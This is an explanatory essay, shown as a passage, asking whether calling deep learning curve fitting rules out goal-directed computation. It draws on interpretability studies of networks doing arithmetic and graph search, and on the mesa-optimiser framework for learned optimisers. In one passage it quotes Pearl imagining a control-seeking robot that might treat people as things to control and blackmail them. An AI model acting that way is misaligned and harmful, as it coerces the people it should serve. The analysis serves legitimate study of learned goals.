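# Whether describing deep learning as "just curve fitting" rules out goal-directed computation

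## What the curve-fitting claim says about goals

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that trains neural networks, which are mathematical functions with a great many adjustable numbers. Training tunes those numbers until the function's outputs closely match a set of examples. Image recognition, modern game-playing programs and the large language models behind chatbots all use this procedure. Statisticians have a much older name for it, curve fitting. Some people argue from the name that because a fitted curve matches patterns, a neural network can only match patterns and cannot search through options, plan ahead or pursue a goal.

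Training a neural network is curve fitting, so the only thing left to dispute is whether that rules out goal-directed computation. The answer matters because many worries about advanced AI concern systems that competently pursue something their builders never intended. If trained networks cannot pursue anything, those worries apply only to other kinds of machines.

### From a line to a network

Fitting a line y = wx + b to the points (1, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 5) means choosing values for its parameters, w and b. A loss function measures how badly the line misses the points, and a common choice is the average of the squared vertical gaps. If w and b both start at zero, the line lies along the x-axis, the gaps are 2, 3 and 5, and the loss is (4 + 9 + 25) / 3, or about 12.67.

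Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. Calculus gives the rate at which the loss changes as each parameter grows, which is about −15.3 for w and −6.7 for b. Both rates are negative, so raising either parameter lowers the loss, and raising w lowers it faster. Each step moves every parameter by a small fraction of its rate, in the direction that lowers the loss. With a fraction of 0.05, w becomes 0.77, b becomes 0.33, and the loss falls to 2.57. After many such steps, the parameters settle near w = 1.5 and b = 0.33, where the loss is about 0.06, the lowest possible for a straight line.

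A deep network uses a much longer formula in place of the line. Each layer multiplies its inputs by some parameters, adds others, and applies a nonlinear function to the result, such as one that turns every negative number into zero. With enough of these operations, the formula can approximate practically any curve. The inputs and outputs can be anything that can be written as numbers, such as the pixels of a photograph and the name of the animal in it, or the text so far and the probability of each possible next word. The training loop is the same (compute the loss, find the rates, nudge the parameters, repeat), but it adjusts millions or billions of parameters at once.

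According to classical statistics, a formula with more parameters than data points can reproduce every point exactly and still give nonsense in between. Slightly oversized networks do behave that way, but very large ones get better again on inputs they weren't trained on. Davis (2024), in *A Surprising Development in the Study of Multi-layer Parameterized Graphical Function Approximators*, suggests that this is because a bigger formula can represent algorithmically simpler functions that fit the same examples.

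Windows on Theory's *The uneasy relationship between deep learning and (classical) statistics*, an essay on a computer science blog, grants that the mathematics and code of deep learning are nearly identical to those of ordinary model fitting, but compares the process to a student learning a skill. Its best evidence is a common two-stage recipe. Engineers train a network on images without labels, for instance by making it reconstruct missing parts, and then fit a simple linear classifier to the network's internal activations. The classifier is textbook statistics, but it relies on the first stage, in which training built an internal description of images that nobody had specified and that serves many other tasks. The recipe shows that training can determine much inside a network that the loss function doesn't specify, though the comparison with a student proves little on its own.

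When training stops, the parameters stay fixed and the loss function is no longer used. The trained network computes the learned function, a mapping from inputs to outputs.

### Where the claim comes from

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award for work on probabilistic reasoning, made the slogan famous. In *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect*, a 2018 interview in Quanta Magazine, Pearl said that deep learning researchers were "all stuck there on the level of associations". Association is the bottom rung of what Pearl calls the ladder of causation, and it covers what one can observe, such as who smokes and how long they live. The middle rung, intervention, covers the effects of actions, such as how making someone smoke five packs a day would change their life expectancy. The top rung covers what would have happened otherwise, such as whether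 an alert 80-year-old smoker would be just as alert if they had never smoked. Pearl's mathematical claim is that one cannot use data from one rung to answer questions from a higher rung without adding assumptions from at least that higher rung. For example, a barometer reading and the air pressure predict each other equally well, so a robot given only the equation relating them cannot tell that changing the reading will not change the weather.

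This complaint is about which questions can be answered with which data, not about goals. *Radical Empiricism and Machine Learning Research* (Pearl, 2021) repeats it at more length and gives three grounds: learning from raw data alone is slow, it yields knowledge in a form that may not support the inferences people need, and its workings are not explained in terms of cause and effect. The same paper allows that learning from raw data may be a valid model of how evolution worked. Since evolution produced creatures with goals, the paper is poor support for the claim that fitting cannot produce such creatures.

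A system that picks an action for its outcome needs some grasp of what its actions bring about, which is a question about intervention, so one could try to argue from limits on causal reasoning to limits on goals. Pearl has since softened his position on those causal limits. He told Mackenzie (2023), in *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, that the ladder's restrictions no longer hold for language models, because text contains information about interventions and counterfactuals that human authors put there. He placed reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the results of its own actions, at "level one and three-fourths". A chess program can learn that one move leads to checkmate more often than another, though in Pearl's view it cannot infer anything about a move it has never tried. Picking a move because it leads to checkmate more often already looks much like pursuing a goal.

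In his 2026 interview on The Peterman Pod, *Turing Award Winner*, Pearl keeps the revised position. He said that language models work from "assumptions-laden world models" that people wrote down, and that the real test would be to give one raw data about patients, smoking and cancer and ask it to do science without the internet's articles. He thinks it would fail. His remarks on goals, however, count against the slogan. When the interviewer proposed a robot that plays with toys and feeds what it finds to a language model, Pearl answered that this was the danger, because a robot with an infant's craving for control would treat people as part of the environment to control, and might blackmail them. In this story the designer supplies the craving, but the fitted model does nothing to prevent it. The older verdict still circulates. *Deep learning has given us machines with truly impressive abilities*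 (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) presented Pearl's line that such machines have "no intelligence" as a quote of the day in November.

François Chollet comes much closer to a claim about goals. In the textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, he calls deep learning models "big, parametric curves fitted to large datasets." He argues that a curve is a kind of database because it stores information, and that this database is static because the curve's parameters do not change after training, so it can only be used to look things up. Chollet then contrasts automatons with intelligent agents. Automatons, among which he counts thermostats, list-sorting programs and trained networks, follow "if this, then that" rules and fail outside them. An agent assembles a model of its situation on the spot, uses it to anticipate different possible futures, and plans for the long term.

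Chollet's database image rests on an argument about learning. He sees a network as a chain of smooth geometric transformations, which works well for perception but poorly for step-by-step logic. A network trained to sort lists of five numbers needs a great deal of data, still makes occasional mistakes, and has to be retrained for lists of ten, while a few lines of Python can sort lists of any length. Yet he concedes that a discrete program can be embedded in a smooth surface, much as a polynomial with enough terms can pass through any set of points. He objects that the necessary network may be unreasonably large, or that training may never find it. This is a much weaker claim than "the only thing you can do is look things up". He also says that a change came in 2024, when the leading systems on his own reasoning benchmark began to search for solutions, or to keep training, while working on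 a problem. He credits one model from this period, OpenAI's o3, with signs of "genuine fluid intelligence". The curve-fitting claim therefore applies at most to a single forward pass, which is one run of a network from input to output with its parameters fixed.

Zack M. Davis, a programmer and blogger, is the most careful of the three. He writes that networks "are still, actually, function approximators", however many pieces the function has. Because functions are so general, he doesn't rule out that one could implement an agent, but an agent emerging inside a network is "not my default guess". He thinks people are more likely to build agents on purpose, with fitted networks as components. He cites the engineer Jack Gallagher, who likens the debate to discussing crash tests with people who insist that a car's wheels must consist of little cars.

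### The argument and its two versions

At full strength, the argument runs like this:

1. Training adjusts the parameters of a function until its outputs match example data.
2. The product is therefore a fixed mapping from inputs to outputs.
3. A mapping that arises this way answers a new input by its resemblance to past examples, without working out what any answer would lead to.
4. Goal-directed computation selects outputs because of the outcome they lead to.
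5. So a trained network does not perform goal-directed computation.

(In reinforcement learning the examples are the system's own past actions and the rewards that followed. The argument carries over.)

Hardly anyone disputes that training is fitting or that its product is a mapping, and the line about goal-directed computation is a definition. The argument therefore depends on the claim about resemblance, which has a strong and a weak version. The strong version is that a fitted function *cannot* work out consequences, and the weak version is that it could, but nobody should expect it to without specific evidence. Chollet's database passages sound like the strong version and his remarks on learnability like the weak one. Davis holds the weak version throughout.

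The difference matters because different evidence counts against each version. A single fitted network that works out consequences would refute the strong version. The weak version is a claim about what usually happens, so a few such networks would not refute it. It becomes less plausible only if such networks turn up repeatedly, under ordinary training, on tasks people care about.

### What would count as a goal

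The strictest standard in common use comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). Under this standard, a system is an optimiser if it internally searches through a space of candidates (outputs, plans, strategies) for those that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". Gradient descent is an optimiser because it searches through parameter settings for a low loss, and a planning program is one too. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in the bottle, but it is not an optimiser because its designer did the searching and the cap does none. Hubinger and colleagues say the same of ordinary image classifiers, which training optimises but which do not in general optimise anything themselves.

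Training could, however, produce a model that is itself an optimiser. Hubinger and colleagues call such a model a mesa-optimiser, from a Greek word they translate as "below", because it sits one level below the training process that produced it. They offer evolution as an analogy, though they warn that it does not hold up under much scrutiny. Natural selection produced both plants, which run on inherited heuristics (rules that link features of the present situation directly to a response), and humans, who make plans.

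Hubinger and colleagues use the term "behavioural objective" for, roughly, the goal that a perfect observer would infer from everything a system does, without looking at its internals. Everything has such an objective, even a brick, which perfectly maximises the objective of doing what that brick does, so having one doesn't distinguish goal-directed systems from other things. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance is less permissive, because under it we attribute beliefs and desires to a thing only where doing so helps predict what it will do. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Evan Hubinger mentioned Dennett's approach among several rival ones and called the 2019 definition "very mechanistic" by comparison.

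A mechanistic definition is the right kind for testing the curve-fitting argument. If behaviour were enough, any chess network that wins games would count as having the goal of winning, and the sceptic's claim that the network doesn't work anything out would be rejected without being examined. But the definition may be too narrow. A footnote in the paper that proposes it leaves open whether search is necessary, or sufficient, for coherent goals. The definition is also vague about what would count as search among millions of multiplications. A network might use information about a position three moves ahead to choose its present move without ever comparing a range of candidates. This look-ahead falls short of optimisation but satisfies the broader definition of goal-directed computation in the argument above.

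Under the strict definition, the strong version of the claim, that fitted functions cannot search, faces a counterexample. Hubinger and colleagues point to TreeQN, a network whose designers built a tree search into the function itself. To value an action, the fitted function searches through a tree of predicted future states. A defender can fairly reply that people put the search there and training only tuned it. But a defender who says this has given up the claim that fitted functions cannot search, and is instead making a claim about what training finds unaided.

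### One function, two methods

Picture four towns on a ring road. From A to B is 1 kilometre, from B to C is 2, from C to D is 1, and from D back to A is 5. Someone wants a device that takes a current town and a destination and gives the next town on the shortest route. There are twelve possible questions, with these answers:

| Current town | To A | To B | To C | To D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | B | B | B |
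| B | A | – | C | C |
| C | B | B | – | D |
| D | C | C | C | – |

The device could store the table and look up each entry, which would make it Chollet's static database. It could instead store the four road lengths and a short program. Given A and D, the program lists both routes round the ring, adds up their lengths (4 kilometres through B and C, 5 by the direct road), keeps the shorter one and returns its first stop, B. This program is an optimiser in the strict sense, yet it computes the same function as the table, because both give the same output for all twelve inputs. Someone who fitted a network to the twelve answers and got a loss of zero would not know whether they had made the table or the program.

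The program and the table behave differently when something changes. If a flood closes the road from B to C and someone enters an enormous length for that road, the program sends traffic for D along the direct road, while the table keeps sending it to B. The program is also retargetable, unlike the table, because it will find the cheapest routes if kilometres are replaced with tolls, with no other alteration.

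The table and the program also differ in size. A table for a thousand towns needs 999,000 entries. If the device must also handle any combination of road closures, the four-town ring alone has 16 versions, and every extra road doubles the count, while the program barely grows. Davis explains why large networks generalise by suggesting that training favours algorithmically simpler functions. If so, it should favour the route-finder on a big enough map, because the route-finder is the simpler function there, which is slightly at odds with his default guess. Pearl similarly argues in The Peterman Pod that faking correct answers to causal questions would take so much memory that "faking it is having it". He allows one exception, copying from people who have already done the work, and he thinks language models do this.

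Saying "it is a function" leaves open whether a trained network contains a route-finder, because the phrase describes both the table and the program. The example does not show that any trained network contains one. The phrase doesn't answer a question that a commenter asked under Davis's essay: "how is the function computed?"

### Redescription and the burden of proof

In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) use the term "Redescription Fallacy" for the mistake of arguing that a system cannot have some capacity simply because its workings can be described in lower-level, less flattering terms. For example, a piano is a collection of hammers striking strings, but it does not follow that a piano cannot produce harmony. The inference is valid only if the critic adds evidence that a system fitting the description is inherently incapable of having that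 capacity.

The bare slogan "it's just curve fitting, so it can't have goals" only redescribes the system, without giving evidence that it lacks goals. The three people above mostly do more than this. Pearl offers a mathematical result as evidence, but it is about causal inference rather than goals. Davis doesn't claim that anything is impossible. Chollet may be wrong, but he gives a real reason why smooth transformations should be bad at step-by-step procedures, and one can test it by training networks on such procedures and examining what they learn.

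A sceptic can accept the fallacy charge and still say that the burden of proof falls on anyone who claims that some larger fitted function plans, since lines do not plan and image classifiers generally do not either. Millière and Buckner supply good support for this. Comparative psychologists have long used Morgan's Canon, a rule against crediting an animal with a sophisticated mental process where a reflex or simple conditioning would explain the behaviour. Millière and Buckner suggest a version for AI, in which memory lookup is the simple explanation to rule out first. Their example of a system that works by lookup is Blockhead, an imaginary machine that the philosopher Ned Block described in 1981, which holds perfect conversations by retrieving prewritten replies. It is reasonable to suspect real networks of something similar, because researchers have trained them to give the "right" answer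 for millions of examples with random labels, which they could only do by memorising, as there was no rule to learn.

That seems the right place to put the burden, but it commits the sceptic to accepting evidence when it arrives. Lookup is the hypothesis that assumes less when a system answers twelve questions about four towns, but it assumes more when a system handles a practically endless supply of unfamiliar situations, because the table would have to be enormous. Millière and Buckner themselves conclude that language models are more than Blockheads. They add that behaviour alone cannot settle what a model is doing, so researchers have to study its internal computations and intervene on them.

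### Four questions for each case

Evidence that could meet the burden has to answer four questions about a given network:

1. Does it represent future states, or candidate moves, plans or answers?
2. Does it choose among them by a score?
3. Does that computation cause the output?
4. Can someone change the goal, with behaviour following?

Researchers usually look for future states with a probe, a small model trained to read a given piece of information from a network's internal activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. The standard test for use is activation patching, in which researchers replace part of the network's internal state with the corresponding part from a different input and check whether the output changes to match. It is harder to show that the network scores the future states, which distinguishes a search that compares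 several paths from look-ahead along one. Another test is to change the goal, which the route-finder passed when tolls replaced kilometres as the quantity to minimise.

The answers need not all agree. Davis describes a system from 2013 that learned to play Atari games by estimating how many points each available action would eventually bring in each situation. Earlier programs of this type kept the estimates in a table, and the 2013 version replaced the table with a neural network. The system usually takes the action with the highest estimate, so it chooses by a score and the score causes the move, although programmers wrote the code that picks the highest number, and that code is outside the network. It is much less clear whether the network represents any future state, since a single number for expected points can be enough to choose an action without any representation of how the points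 will be earned. Nobody can give the finished system a new goal by editing one entry, because every estimate it makes depends on the old reward.

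## Networks trained on arithmetic, and what approximation theorems prove

Two theorems are used in arguments about what neural networks can do, but neither shows how a given network gets its answers. People who think networks can do anything often cite the theorem that a large enough network can approximate practically any function. Sceptics cite a theorem that describes a trained network as a weighted comparison with its training examples. Researchers have had to look inside networks to learn how they get their answers, and some of their most complete results are for networks that do arithmetic.

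### The universal approximation theorem

George Cybenko and, separately, Kurt Hornik and colleagues published the first versions of the universal approximation theorem in 1989. It concerns networks with one hidden layer, meaning a single layer of units (neurons) between input and output. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the inputs, adds a constant and applies a fixed nonlinear function σ. The output is a weighted sum of the results:

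g(x) = C σ(Ax + b)

Here A, b and C hold the parameters. The theorem requires σ to be continuous and not a polynomial. The 1989 versions assumed an S-shaped σ, but later mathematicians relaxed this. For any continuous function f on a closed and bounded region of inputs, and any tolerance ε greater than zero, a network with enough neurons has some choice of A, b and C that keeps g within ε of f everywhere in that region. A polynomial σ doesn't work because, for example, a sum of quadratics is still a quadratic, however many one adds.

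The theorem is easy to see for a single input. If σ turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged, three neurons can make a tent, σ(x) − 2σ(x − 1) + σ(x − 2), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then falls to 0 at x = 2 and stays there. Adding up tents centred on every whole number, each multiplied by the value of f there, gives a lookup table of those values with straight lines filling the gaps. Narrower tents give a closer fit.

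The theorem guarantees that good parameters exist, but not that gradient descent will find them. It also does not specify how a network computes f. In the four-town example, a network that holds the table and one that holds the route-finder would both satisfy it. The theorem guarantees nothing outside the chosen region. For example, tents fitted to a sine wave between 0 and 10 give exactly zero at 20.

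The theorem refutes the claim that no network could represent a planner's behaviour, because for any finite list of questions and answers, there is a continuous function that matches it. But the theorem isn't evidence that a trained network plans, since it applies equally to networks that only look up answers.

### Domingos's kernel theorem

The sceptic's best theorem comes from the computer scientist Pedro Domingos. A kernel machine is an older kind of learning system that answers a new input x by comparing it with each training example:

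y = a₁K(x, x₁) + a₂K(x, x₂) + … + aₘK(x, xₘ) + b

The kernel K measures how similar two inputs are, and each aᵢ is the weight of one example. *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (Domingos, 2020) proved that gradient descent with infinitesimally small steps produces a model of this form, whatever the network's architecture. In that paper, b is the model's output before training.

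The line-fitting example shows where the formula comes from. One step of gradient descent from zero gave w ≈ 0.77 and b ≈ 0.33, so the line predicts 3.4 at x = 4. The same prediction also follows from the examples alone. Two inputs count as similar if the same changes to the parameters move both outputs. A small increase in w moves the output at x by x times as much, and a small increase in b moves every output by the same amount, so the similarity of 4 and xᵢ is 4xᵢ + 1. This gives 5, 9 and 13 for the examples at 1, 2 and 3. Each example's weight is its gap (2, 3 or 5) times 1/30, which is the step size times the 2/3 from differentiating the loss. Multiplying each similarity by its weight and adding the results gives (2 × 5 + 3 × 9 + 5 × 13) / 30 = 3.4.

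In a deep network these similarities change as the parameters move, so Domingos adds them up along the whole path of training:

K(x, x′) = ∫ ∇y(x) · ∇y(x′) dt

The symbol ∇y(x) lists how fast the output at x changes with each parameter. Domingos concludes that a network's parameters are a superposition of its training examples. He doubts the common view that deep learning discovers new representations of the data, and thinks the theorem helps explain why networks can fail badly on inputs far from any example. If he is right, he seems to have proved the disputed premise of the curve-fitting argument, that a fitted mapping's output depends on how closely the input resembles the training examples.

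In an ordinary kernel machine the weights are fixed, but Domingos notes that his aᵢ and b depend on the new input x. Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, find this dependence hard to interpret. They point out that the proof gives an exact kernel machine for the rate at which the output changes during training. They also extended the theorem to steps of realistic size, which adds an error term. They agree with Domingos about how networks behave in practice. Their own networks handled simple tasks perfectly but could not extrapolate far from the training examples on a harder task, recovering a shape from its boundary.

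The bigger problem for the sceptic is that "similar" means so little here. Even for the straight line, 4 is more similar to 100 (a score of 401) than to itself (17). Domingos notes that the peaks of a sine wave are all close together by this measure, however far apart they are. Calculating ∇y(x) also requires working through what the network does with x, so any algorithm inside the network is also inside K.

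Suppose, for example, that the route-finder's parameters are the four road lengths, its output is the length of the shortest route between two towns, and gradient descent adjusts the road lengths to match known distances. Lengthening a road by a metre lengthens a trip by a metre if the shortest route uses that road, and otherwise changes nothing. The similarity of two trips at any moment in training is therefore the number of roads their shortest routes share. With the true lengths, A to D (through B and C) and B to D share two roads, so their similarity is 2. Working this out requires finding both shortest routes. The route-finder is an optimiser in the strict sense and Domingos's formula describes it, so being a kernel machine in this sense doesn't rule out search. (Exact ties between routes put kinks in the output, but so does the σ that zeroes negative numbers.)

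### A network that adds on a circle

Chollet's doubt that smooth transformations suit step-by-step procedures is easier to test. Carrying a digit in addition is such a procedure, so researchers can train a network to add and look at what it does.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to add modulo 113. In this arithmetic the number after 112 is 0, so 100 + 20 = 7. The main network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It received each number as a separate symbol, with no indication that 6 comes after 5.

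The network soon got every training pair right and did badly on the rest, as a lookup table would. Nanda and colleagues kept training it on the same pairs. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the other pairs climbed to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

By then the network was adding by rotation. A 12-hour clock face shows the method on a smaller scale. To add 9 and 5, turn each number into an angle, at 30 degrees per hour: 270 and 150 degrees. The network stores each angle as its cosine and sine, here (0, −1) and (−0.87, 0.5). It then combines them with two identities from school trigonometry:

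- cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B = 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5
- sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B = (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87

These are the cosine and sine of 60 degrees, which is 2 o'clock. To read off the answer, the network gives each candidate c a score, the cosine of the angle between c and the sum. The right answer scores 1, but its neighbours score 0.87, which is uncomfortably close. The remedy is to repeat the calculation with a clock whose hand turns faster, say 150 degrees per hour, and add the scores:

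| Candidate | 30° per hour | 150° per hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0.00 |
| **2** | 1.00 | 1.00 | **2.00** |
| 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 8 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −2.00 |

The main network used five such clocks. Adding 1 turned their hands by 14/113, 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 and 52/113 of a full circle.

A network could contain periodic patterns without using the trigonometric method to compute its answers, so Nanda and colleagues tested whether this one uses it. They found that the formula for the scores accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's outputs. Replacing 433 of the 512 neurons in the middle layer with simple trigonometric formulas left accuracy unchanged and raised the loss by only 3%. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the output did serious damage, while deleting everything except those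 five cut the loss by 70%. Removing the ten directions in the middle layer that carry the five cosines and sines made the network perform worse than random guessing. The network therefore produces its answers by this method, and the rest is mostly noise.

Knowing the frequencies also allowed them to see when the method appeared. For the first 1,400 passes the network memorised and made no use of them. Between 1,400 and 9,400 it gradually shifted to rotation, although its loss on unseen pairs barely moved. The sudden improvement came afterwards, as the network shed what it had memorised. The rotation method did not win by fitting the data better, since memorising already fitted the training pairs. Nanda and colleagues trace its success to weight decay, a standard part of many training recipes that constantly pulls all parameters towards zero. Rotation needs smaller parameters than a memorised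 table does. Without weight decay or some similar pressure, their networks never generalised. In Domingos's formula, the effect of such a pressure goes into b, outside the comparisons with examples. (His proof doesn't strictly cover the variant of gradient descent used here either.)

Chollet is half right. The network did not learn to carry, and it can't handle a new modulus, just as his sorting network couldn't handle a longer list. But it didn't need to carry, because a rotation past the top of the circle wraps round by itself. Gradient descent found a smooth method that is practically exact for a discrete task. This result may not extend to other tasks, since modular addition suits circles unusually well.

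None of this is goal-directed computation. The network works out the sum as an angle, then scores all 113 candidates and favours the highest. The scoring resembles search, but it only converts the angle back into a number. The network represents no future states, and no outcome guides the choice. It is still a counterexample to the idea that a fitted function can only look up or interpolate, because it works out the answer for about 9,000 pairs absent from its training data.

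The finding has held up fairly well, though the details vary. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that earlier researchers found different mechanisms under different training settings, and proposes a more abstract algorithm that these mechanisms share. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) extends the result to a diffusion model, a kind of network that generates images. Given pictures of numbers to add, the model also generalised late and used the same trigonometric identities.

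### Arithmetic inside language models

A network trained only on addition modulo 113 is very different from a language model, which learns arithmetic as a small part of learning to predict text. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models (two sizes of Llama 3, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J) do arithmetic, and found that they use what the researchers call a "bag of heuristics".

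Nikankin and colleagues first used activation patching to locate the parts of each model that matter for arithmetic. In the smaller Llama model, about 200 neurons in each of 16 layers were enough for nearly all of its performance on a given operation. They then checked which problems activated each neuron. When the model computes 226 − 68, a neuron that responds to subtractions with results between 150 and 180 contributes to the output, and neurons that respond to other patterns in the numbers make smaller contributions. No single neuron determines the answer, but their combined contributions give 158 the highest score. The researchers could match 91% of the important neurons to a simple rule of this kind.

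To test whether the rules produce the answers, they switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy on sums to which the rule applied fell by 29% on average, from a baseline of 95%, and fell less on other sums. Switching off neurons from several of a sum's rules at once reduced accuracy far more. The models' mistakes were also consistent with the rules producing the answers. Plenty of rules applied to the sums that the model got wrong, but their combined push towards the right answer was slightly weaker. In Pythia, whose developers published snapshots from its training, the rules built up gradually, with no sign that they replaced an earlier method.

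This is good evidence for the weak version of the curve-fitting claim, that we shouldn't expect ordinary training to produce anything more sophisticated than heuristics. It isn't evidence that the model looks up stored answers, and Nikankin and colleagues also reject memorisation as an explanation.

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) argue that language models add by rotation rather than heuristics. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and a later Llama model on sums of numbers from 0 to 99. On their account, all three models store a number as a position on a line and on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. Together these form a kind of helix. For 47 + 38, rotating the 10-circle gives a last digit of 5, while the 100-circle and the line put the answer around 85. In GPT-J, middle layers combine the two numbers into a helix for their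 sum, and later layers read the answer from it.

Their main test was again patching. They rebuilt GPT-J's internal state for the first number in a sum from only the nine quantities in the helix formula, then inserted it into a run on a different sum. This raised the model's score for the answer matching the inserted number by 7.2 points. Inserting the complete state raised it by 8.3 points, while inserting a state rebuilt from a polynomial of the same size raised it by only 3.1. Deleting the helix hurt addition about as much as deleting the whole state.

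The two accounts may be less opposed than their titles suggest. A neuron that fires for even numbers is responding to the helix's period-2 component, and one that fires for results from 150 to 180 could be responding to part of its linear component. A rotation spread over hundreds of neurons might well look like a bag of rules when the neurons are examined one at a time. Nikankin and colleagues accept that such periodic features exist but consider them only part of the mechanism. The helix seems the better description of addition, because so few quantities recover so much of the behaviour. The heuristics look stronger for other operations, since the helix did worse than a generic statistical summary on three of the five further tasks that Kantamneni and Tegmark tried, including division. GPT-J and Pythia also got about a fifth of these two-digit sums wrong, so their addition is not especially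 reliable.

Researchers have mistaken an algorithm for a disorderly method before. Networks can also learn to multiply modulo a prime, but earlier analyses found so many frequencies at work that multiplication seemed to need a different and less intelligible method than addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the way those analyses ordered the numbers. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. Since 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, one can multiply them by adding the exponents, which gives 3⁶, or 1 (2 × 4 = 8, which is 1 modulo 7). When the numbers are listed by their exponents, the extra frequencies disappear and the analysis shows that the network is again adding on a circle. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they chose their categories of rule by what humans can recognise, and that models which read numbers one digit at a time might work differently.

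### Does training search for programs?

Zach Furman, who researches deep learning theory, thinks the addition network is typical. *Deep learning as program synthesis* (Furman, 2026) proposes that training succeeds because it does something like searching possible programs for a simple one that explains the data. The ideal version of this is Solomonoff induction, a mathematical scheme from the 1960s that considers every program consistent with the data and favours the shortest. No computer can run it, but Furman hypothesises that gradient descent achieves similar results through an efficient process that nobody yet understands.

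Besides the addition network, Furman cites an image classifier whose car detector combines simpler detectors for wheels, windows and car bodies, which other detectors can reuse. He also argues from the universal approximation theorem. A network that covers its inputs with tents needs exponentially more of them as the number of inputs grows, and for a photograph it would need more neurons than there are atoms in the universe. No method can avoid such growth for arbitrary functions. Since real networks need far fewer neurons, the functions they learn must have some special structure. Furman thinks it is the kind programs have, with small steps built into larger ones. He also points to the networks that can memorise random labels but generalise when the labels are real. A search biased toward short programs would behave this way, because no short program generates random labels.

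Furman acknowledges that these cases prove that networks can learn algorithms, not that they usually do, and that clean results like the one for modular addition are rare. He argues that messy internals prove little, since a neuroscientist who examined a games console one transistor at a time would also find a mess. That is fair, but it means that almost no failure to find a program would count against the hypothesis. The hypothesis also has theoretical gaps. Because programs are discrete and parameters are continuous, it isn't clear where one program ends and another begins, or how the small steps of gradient descent could lead to a good one.

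One of several objections in the comments came from a reader who did a doctorate in a program synthesis lab. The reader quoted a saying from the field, "Learning programs is generalized curve-fitting," implying that Furman had only restated a truism. Furman answered that it is trivial to call programs a kind of function, but surprising that a general method for fitting functions should behave like a search for simple programs. The saying also doesn't support the sceptic, because if learning a program is a form of curve fitting, calling something curve fitting can't show that it hasn't learned a program.

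Another commenter, Artemy, objected that there is no need to discuss programs because generalisation depends only on the function a network computes. A complete table for modular addition, for example, gives the same answers as the rotation method. Furman replied that gradient descent adjusts a particular implementation rather than the function itself, so two networks that compute the same function can change in different ways under further training. The implementation matters even more for questions about goals, as it did with the table and the route-finder.

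The most damaging objection came from a commenter called Mixa, who recalled an experiment in which a network had to answer several easy yes-or-no questions about images and report whether the number of "yes" answers was odd. A short program could do this by answering each question and then counting, yet training failed beyond about four questions. When the network also received the answers to the individual questions, it could handle up to 20. Furman agreed that gradient descent can't find everything a network can represent, and gave pseudorandom number generators as an example. Someone could write a good generator into a network's parameters by hand, but if gradient descent could reliably discover such generators from their output, it would break modern cryptography.

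In Furman's picture, training searches for a program, but the program it finds need not search, as the addition network shows. If training favours short programs, though, it should sometimes produce planners, as with the route-finder on a big map, and the weak version of the curve-fitting claim would then be hard to defend. Mixa's example is a reason not to take this for granted. Gradient descent may fail to find a short program even when one exists, and a network with a fixed number of layers can carry out only a limited number of steps in one forward pass.

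## Networks trained to find paths in graphs

Finding a route is the clearest test of whether a fitted function can carry out search. A person wrote the route-finder in the four-town example, but in the experiments below, researchers trained networks on many small maps and tested them on new ones. In some cases, they also worked out how the networks found routes. Mathematicians call such a map a graph, its places nodes, and the links between them edges. In a directed graph, each edge runs only one way. Simple proofs have the same structure, with statements as nodes and "if this, then that" as edges, so a network that can't find paths will also have trouble finding proofs.

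### Depth-first search, one token at a time

Depth-first search is a classic way to explore an unfamiliar graph. From the current node, the search moves to any neighbour it hasn't visited. If there isn't one, it goes back to the node from which it first reached the current one and continues from there. It stops when it reaches the target.

Suppose there are five one-way roads: A→B, B→D, D→A, A→C and C→E. A search from A to E might try B first, then D. The only road out of D leads to A, which the search has already visited, so it backs up to B and then to A, goes to C, and reaches E. The trace is A B D B A C E. Without a memory of visited nodes, the search could circle through A, B and D forever.

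*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) shows how a transformer can write this trace. The input lists the edges, the target and the starting node. Each forward pass outputs one token (the unit in which language models read and write), here the name of a node. That token then joins the input for the next pass.

| Trace so far | Unvisited neighbours | Node to back up to | Output |
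|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, C | – | B |
| A B | D | A | D |
| A B D | none | B | B |
| A B D B | none | A | A |
| A B D B A | C | – | C |
| A B D B A C | E | A | E |

Two layers are enough to carry out this search. The first copies information from each token to the next, so that the second token of every edge contains both ends of the road, and every node in the trace also contains the node before it. The second layer has two attention heads, components that pick out relevant tokens and copy information from them. One head handles forward moves by adding, say, 2 points to every node that a road from the current node leads to and subtracting 2 from every node already in the trace, with negative totals counting as zero. The other head adds 1 point to the node to back up to. At D, node A scores 2 − 2 = 0 and B scores 1, so the network outputs B. Later, at A, node C scores 2, so the network outputs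 C.

The target doesn't affect these scores and only determines when to stop, so each forward pass of the two-layer network follows a heuristic. The search exists only in the combination of many passes and the growing text, which is consistent with a sceptic's view.

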